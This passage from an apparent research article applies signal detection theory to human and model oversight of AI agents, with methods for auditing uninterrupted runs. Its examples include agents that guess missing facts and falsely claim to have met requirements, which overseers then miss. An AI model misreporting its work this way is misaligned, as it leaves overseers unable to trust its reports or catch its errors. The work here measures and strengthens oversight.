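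When hits and false alarms fall together, the criterion has risen. (Klein and Feltmate describe the shift in the opposite direction at one point, but that does not fit the hit and false-alarm rates they describe.) The criterion also rose somewhat during the session, more so when targets were rare, while d′ did not change with time. People who expect few targets seem to want stronger evidence before they report one. This is partly sensible, because the best criterion rises as failures become rarer.

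Experiments with planted errors may overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, two-thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, and one participant began to suspect a trap. A developer whose agent is usually right has less reason to be suspicious.

### Why did the testers catch fewer commands later on?

Refusals by Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to about 5% during a session, perhaps because the testers came to need stronger evidence before objecting (a rising criterion). The older research gives some support to this explanation, since permission prompts arrive slowly and wait for an answer, and each tester saw only one planted command among dozens of real ones.

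But the testers may just as easily have stopped reading. Railways have long required drivers to press a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals to show that they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), these responses become so automatic that drivers can make them correctly even when they are less vigilant. People can come to answer permission prompts just as automatically. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people handle routine decisions with quick, automatic thinking and do not easily switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task.

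The previous section showed that lower sensitivity or a higher criterion could explain the fall to 5%. A failure to read could also explain it, and the hit rate alone is not enough to distinguish the three. The table is again based on the assumption that testers wrongly refused 3% of harmless commands at the start.

| What changed during the session | Dangerous commands refused late on | Harmless commands refused late on |
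|---|---|---|
| Testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones | 5% | 3% |
| Testers stopped reading seven prompts in ten | 5% | 0.9% |
| Testers wanted stronger evidence before refusing | 5% | 0.5% |

A fall in sensitivity alone would be easy to identify from these refusals, but distinguishing a refusal rate of 0.9% from one of 0.5% would take about 3,000 harmless prompts from late in the sessions. Response times would probably help more, since a person who approves a long command in half a second has not read it.

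Laboratory results may not carry over to this kind of work. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) notes that many vigilance tasks are boring and undemanding, and cautions against assuming that busy office workers behave like people doing those tasks.

### Experiments that measured both

*Beyond Accuracy* estimated d′ and c, but its overseers were five language models. Each had to accept or reject another model's recommendation, such as a French restaurant in Nashville for a user with conditions on price, food and service. The restaurant either met every condition or broke one, and when it broke one, a review shown to the overseer always revealed the problem. The researchers varied the account that came with the recommendation, from none to a list of steps that the recommending model had supposedly taken. The most elaborate account included a claim that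 the model had rechecked the condition that the faulty recommendations broke.

| Account with the recommendation | Faulty recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Unlike Anthropic's testers, these overseers rejected work on weak evidence. The researchers conclude that longer accounts make overseers more suspicious but no less able to spot errors. That fits the averages but not the most affected model, Qwen3-Next. Its false alarms rose from 58% to 96% and its c fell from −1.29 to −2.05. These figures imply that its d′ fell from about 2.2 to below 1, meaning it largely stopped distinguishing correct work from faulty work. The two Claude models in the experiment changed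 little.

Labeling each review with the restaurant it described cut Qwen3-Next's false alarm rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65% and brought its sensitivity (d′) back to about 2. Without the labels, about 60% of the overseers' wrong rejections cited uncertainty about which restaurant a review described, and none did once the labels were added. Longer accounts still raised the false alarm rates of the three susceptible models.

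The overseers caught almost every error in all conditions, so the experiment can't show whether a long account would hide subtler errors. People might also react differently from models, since a long account that makes a model suspicious might reassure a person.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* measured both quantities in 290 people, who looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the system but got no recommendation. c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower among people who received a recommendation than among those who had no help, depending on what came with the recommendation. c did not differ reliably between people who only explored the evidence and those who had no help, and d′ did not differ reliably between any of the groups.

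A hit in this experiment was finding a theme that was really there, so a lower c meant that people were readier to accept that a theme existed, not readier to object to the AI system. People might likewise accept an agent's claim that its work is finished on less evidence, but the experiment did not test that. The study also found that people with more knowledge of the task had a higher d′ but a similar c, so expertise may help supervisors see more without changing how much evidence they want before they act.

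### Summaries of what the agent did

Most agents show the user a record of their steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could use this record to find errors. Their agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser to answer questions such as how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium question ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and guessed it, and only half of the participants in those attempts noticed.

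The researchers then tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linking each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each. The last two columns are not the researchers' own. They use the usual formulas, with half a case substituted for any count of zero.

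| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers not accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 8% (1 of 12) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Text with links | 52% | 17% (2 of 12) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Checklist | 65% | 0% (0 of 12) | 2.1 | 0.7 |

People caught more errors with the text than with the flowchart, but they also doubted more right answers, so they seem to have objected more readily without being better at spotting errors. With the checklist, they caught more errors and doubted no right answers. These differences are only suggestive, because each summary came with different questions and a single person changes a false-alarm figure by 8 points. For some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

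The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original record of steps and four with a new display that added the checklist and linked it to the evidence. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. They did find errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

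It did change how sure they were, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What the participant did | Confidence with the original record | Confidence with the new display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the original record, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, as a high criterion for objecting predicts. They might have caught a few more errors if they had objected at a lower level of doubt. With the new display, they were just as sure of wrong answers as of right ones, so encouraging them to act on their doubts would have done little good.

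The checklist probably reassured people because it relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and they did worst with the flowchart, which emphasised that process most.

### Changes that help people see errors

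The most promising changes give the person evidence that does not depend on the agent's account of itself, such as a test that fails on a refund or a list of the files a command actually changed. The labels in *Beyond Accuracy* also helped overseers tell errors from correct work, since false alarms fell while nearly every error was still caught, but they have been tested only with models as overseers. A longer description of the agent's steps made some models object more often, and a tidier one made people more confident in their mistakes.

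Telling people how they have done may also help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% after seeing the results of their work. They were no more likely to go beyond the automatic checks (about 91% did so in both rounds), but their tests were more often relevant to the task. When their tests exposed a defect, they were also more likely to recognise it (19 of 20 participants, up from 11 of 15). This looks more like better checking than general suspicion, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence when they missed a defect hardly changed.

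A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. This comparison is fragile because the smaller group contained only six people, who always met the silent defect at the end of a round, when they may have been in a hurry. The study's overall figures also imply 14 successes after a visible failure, but these two groups total 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%, and chance could plausibly explain the difference between the groups.

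Even if the effect is real, it could be a change in how readily people object (their criterion) rather than in how well they detect errors. Some participants saw a visible failure and then correct code. The number of them who suspected a fault in the correct code would show whether the failure had sharpened their judgement or only made them warier. Greater wariness can still be useful when missed errors have serious consequences. Simply asking people to pay attention seems less useful, since a telephone call did more good in Mackworth's experiment.

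## How can a team count false alarms and misses in its own logs?

A team can count false alarms and misses if it keeps the runs that nobody interrupted and checks a random sample of them. Researchers who study medical tests have long had the same problem with unflagged cases, because they often find out whether patients have the disease only when the test is positive.

### What goes wrong when a team checks only interrupted runs

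To find out how well a scan detects cancer, researchers compare it with a biopsy. But few patients with a normal scan have a biopsy, so nobody learns how many of them had cancer. Statisticians call this partial verification. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 invented patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients with this result |
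|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a hit rate of 91%. But 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with a normal scan had cancer, so about 50 of all 400 patients with a normal scan probably did. The scan therefore caught about 67 of an estimated 117 cancers, or 57%. The false-alarm rate also falls, from 42% to 9%. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983.

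A team that labels only its interrupted runs finds no misses, so its hit rate comes out at 100%, though its precision is still correct. The same thing happens in medicine when only patients with abnormal scans get biopsies. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* adds the condition that the decision to check a case must depend only on the test result, which here is whether the run was interrupted. If the team labels only the interruptions that somebody complained about, its precision will be wrong too.

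### Auditing the runs that nobody stopped

The correction becomes a procedure for agent logs:

1. Choose the standard (outcome, evidence, preference or cost) and the unit (action, turn or run) before reading any logs.
2. Collect every run from a fixed period and separate the interrupted runs from those left alone.
3. Label all the interrupted runs as going wrong or going well.
4. Draw a random sample of the runs left alone and label them by the same rules.
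5. Hide from the labeller whether anyone stepped in.
6. Multiply each labelled run by the number of runs it represents. If the team labels one run in ten, each counts as ten.

The developer in the first section interrupted 100 of 1,000 runs. The team labels all 100 and finds 60 that were failing. It then draws 90 of the other 900 and finds 14 failures, which represent about 140 misses. The last step matters a great deal:

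| What the team counts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the interrupted runs | 100% (60 of 60) | 100% (40 of 40) | – | – |
| Interrupted and audited runs, unweighted | 81% (60 of 74) | 34% (40 of 116) | 1.28 | −0.24 |
| Interrupted and audited runs, weighted | 30% (60 of 200) | 5% (40 of 800) | 1.12 | 1.08 |

Without the weights, the developer seems to object readily and catch most failures. In fact, the developer seldom objects and misses most of them.

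The number of failures would vary from one sample of 90 runs to another. The 95% interval is about 85 to 220 misses, which puts the hit rate between about 21% and 41%. That range is wide, but it rules out both a developer who caught every failure and one who caught one in ten. The team could not have ruled out either from the interrupted runs alone. At ten minutes a run, labelling the 90 extra runs would take 15 hours.

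Weighting assumes that the labelled runs resemble the unlabelled ones, which is a safe assumption if the team picks the runs to label at random. Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a cervical cancer study in which only a random subset of the women whose first examination showed nothing abnormal had a more thorough one. A team that audits whichever runs people happen to remember can't safely assume that those runs resemble the rest.

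Some logs may be missing or unreadable. Naaktgeboren and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, once as if every missing case had the disease and once as if none did. Suppose nine of the 90 sampled logs are unreadable and the other 81 contain the 14 failures. The estimate is 140 misses if all nine runs succeeded and 230 if all nine failed, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 21% to 30%, before accounting for sampling error.

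### Getting more from the same number of labels

Auditing 180 runs instead of 90, and finding failures at the same rate, would narrow the range for the hit rate to about 24% to 38%. A cheaper way is to oversample the runs most likely to have failed. Suppose that 150 of the 900 runs look risky because the final test failed, the agent changed files outside the project, or the user returned to the same task within a day. The team again labels 90 runs:

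| Runs left alone | Number | Labelled | Failing | Each counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 150 | 30 | 23 | 5 | 115 |
| Other | 750 | 60 | 2 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Total | 900 | 90 | 25 | – | 140 |

The interval is now about 108 to 203 misses, and the hit rate is between about 23% and 36%. The range is a third narrower for the same amount of work. Without the weights, the team would wrongly estimate 250 misses from 25 failures in 90 runs. Poor guesses about which runs are risky make the estimate less precise, but they do not bias it as long as the team samples at random within each group and uses the right weights.

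The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the 750 ordinary runs, where the team found only two failures. Cronin and Vickers show that the correction is unstable when it rests on so few cases. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the estimated hit rate from 77% to 87%. They also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a hit rate of 100% because the researchers found no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

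Teams with good agents will often find too few failures in an audit to estimate the hit rate, the share of failing runs that the developer stopped, with much precision. Suppose an agent fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the developer stops 6 of the failing runs and leaves the other 14 among the 945 runs left alone. The true hit rate is 30%. A team that audits one in ten of the runs left alone will find no failures almost a quarter of the time, and will calculate a hit rate of 100%. If it finds one failure, the estimate is 38%, and if it finds two, 23%. A team that finds none should report how many it could have overlooked. Zero failures in 95 audited runs is compatible with about 30 misses, or a hit rate of 17%. Combining several months of logs would help if the agent has not changed much over that time.

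### Labelling both groups in the same way

A labeller who knows that someone stopped a run may look harder for a reason to call it a failure. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) warn in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* that a test looks too accurate when the people who establish the true diagnosis know its result, so they ask researchers to state what those people knew.

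Deleting the user's message isn't enough to hide an interruption, because the log still stops halfway through the task. Under the evidence standard, the team can cut off the logs of uninterrupted runs at similar points and ask of every log whether a careful person would have stopped the agent there. Under the outcome standard, the team needs to replay the interrupted runs to the end and score all the results with the same test.

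A team can undercount misses if it uses different kinds of evidence for different runs, such as the final test for those left alone and a reviewer's opinion for the interrupted ones. Medical researchers call this differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with a normal or nearly normal scan, 57 had the standard X-ray examination of the arteries. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. If the second method misses some clots, the researchers will count those patients' scans as correct when they were wrong. In the same way, a team relying on a final test that overlooks silent defects would count some of the developer's misses as correct decisions not to interrupt.

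It also helps to test the labelling rules before using them. Wang, Wen and colleagues, who studied where errors enter failed runs, wrote a four-page protocol and tried it on 20 runs. They found 14 points where their definitions did not fit the runs, for example when a run reached the right answer by a faulty process. They also searched the original logs and found that in 26 of one system's 58 runs, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent and the surrounding software had then produced a final answer that no agent wrote. Labelling rules need to specify whether such a run counts as going wrong, since no interruption could have corrected the agent.

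Labellers can also disagree about when a run went wrong. In 37 of 88 runs, the model that Wang, Wen and colleagues used placed the start of the error earlier than human labellers placed the decisive mistake. This is partly because the model looked for the first departure that led to the failure, while the people looked for the step whose correction would have prevented it. A team that counts single actions could therefore record a miss at different steps, depending on which of these it looks for.

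### Two shortcuts that mislead

Many teams already have a model that rates finished sessions, but a low rating doesn't prove that the agent was failing. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions. In one common pattern, mentioned in the first section, users had ended the session before the agent could deliver anything. In another, the agent had done work unrelated to the request. Stopping the agent might be a mistake in the first case and would be right in the second, yet all 50 sessions were rated between 2 and 15 out of 100.

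Suppose that 30 of the developer's 40 false alarms ended the session and earned a low rating. A team relying on ratings would count those 30 as hits and calculate precision as 90% instead of 60%, so ruining more good runs would make the developer look better.

Ratings also leave out sessions that were never logged. The average rating in SWE-chat is 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 65.9 if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and deserved a score of zero, and to 51.2 if 30% had.

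The other shortcut is to treat users' own interruptions as the correct answers and train a model to predict them. Guo and colleagues did this with web agents. At each step, the model received the history, the current page and the agent's proposed action, then chose whether to ask the user or let the agent continue. They trained it on 1,247 steps and tested it on 251, leaving out users who never interrupted. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 score (a combined measure of precision and hit rate).

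| Model | Accuracy | Predicted an interruption where the user stepped in (37 steps) | Predicted one where the user did not (214 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that never interrupts | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, untrained on these data | 74.1% | 8 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, untrained on these data | 68.1% | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained on these data | 68.1% | 16 | 59 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on these data | 85.3% | 8 | 8 |

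The trained model was no more accurate than a rule that never interrupts, although it found 8 of the 37 interruptions. Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4% to 63.4%. These are percentage-point gains over the same small models before training, which were right on only 24% and 18% of the steps.

Better accuracy would not solve the main problem, because the recorded interruptions include needless ones and leave out every miss. A model that copied the developer in the first section perfectly would interrupt the same 40 good runs and miss the same 140 failing ones. Guo and colleagues sorted their users into four groups by how often and how late they stepped in and whether they gave control back to the agent. Models trained on one group's behaviour generally predicted that group best, so a model trained on a group that interrupts too much will do the same. A team that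 has audited its logs can train on the audit labels instead, so that the model learns from the misses and does not copy the false alarms.

Predicting what users will do can still make an agent more pleasant to use. Guo and colleagues added their predictor to a browser agent, which then asked the user to step in only when the predictor forecast an interruption. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the version without the predictor. Only four of the sixteen had used both versions, and all four had tried the old one first. The questions covered effort, control and speed, among other things, so the ratings don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

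### Which numbers to publish together

Cohen and colleagues ask researchers to publish the full table of test results against true diagnoses, with a diagram of how many patients reached each stage, and to give a margin of error for every estimate. For the developer's 1,000 runs, that comes to:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted runs labelled | 100 of 100, with 60 failing | – |
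| Runs left alone and labelled | 90 of 900, with 14 failing | – |
| Base rate | 20% | 14% to 28% |
| Precision | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Hit rate | 30% | 21% to 41% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 4.7% to 5.6% |
| d′ | 1.12 | 0.80 to 1.46 |
| c | 1.08 | 0.95 to 1.19 |

The intervals, except the one for precision, account only for sampling error in the audit. The false-alarm rate is much more certain than the hit rate because most runs left alone were going well, even if the audit sample was unrepresentative. If a team publishes the counts in the first two rows, others can check the remaining rows.

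The table also needs a few sentences giving the standard and unit, the dates, the agent's version, and what the labellers knew. Cohen and colleagues recommend reporting how many cases were unclear and how the researchers handled them. Leaving out the unclear runs would probably make a monitor look better, because people are most likely to be wrong about those runs.

### Using the error rate to decide how often to check

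A team that knows how often its agent goes wrong can also decide how often to ask the user to check its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use commercial agents that showed their results only at the end. In 33 of 40 trials, people checked whether the result was right, searched the steps from the beginning for the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo the rest.

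Their model uses the chance that each action succeeds and the time needed to confirm a result, inspect an action and redo one. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. A simpler version shows the trade-off. Let *C* be the time one check takes, *q* the chance that an action goes wrong, *D* the time to inspect one action when looking for an error, and *R* the time to redo one. Checking every *k* actions costs *C* ÷ *k* per action. An error falls on average halfway between two checks, so it costs about *k* × (*D* + *R*) ÷ 2 to find and repair. The total is lowest when:

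*k* = √(2*C* ÷ (*q* × (*D* + *R*)))

Suppose a check takes 20 seconds, inspecting an action takes 5 seconds, and redoing one takes 15 seconds. If 20% of 20-action runs fail, the chance of an error at each action, *q*, is about 1.1%, and the user should check about every 13 actions. If *q* is 10%, the user should check every four or five actions. If only 2% of runs fail, the best interval is about 45 actions, which is longer than the run, so one check at the end is enough.

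Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when it made it in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late.

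The saving would probably be smaller in practice. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, but only about two-thirds would at the success rates the researchers assumed. Those rates also describe weak agents that finish only about a third of their tasks correctly. The study compared scheduled checks only with a single check at the end, so it does not show whether they are better than letting people interrupt whenever they like.

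Another assumption of the model is that a person who checks will notice any error. In the first study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials, and miss rates were much higher in the permission-prompt and code-review experiments. A missed error stays in the run and becomes harder to repair, and the person has still spent time checking. A team could measure how often this happens by auditing a random sample of the checks its users approved, just as it would audit the runs they left alone.

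The formula accounts only for time, so it might let an agent delete a database between two checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is.
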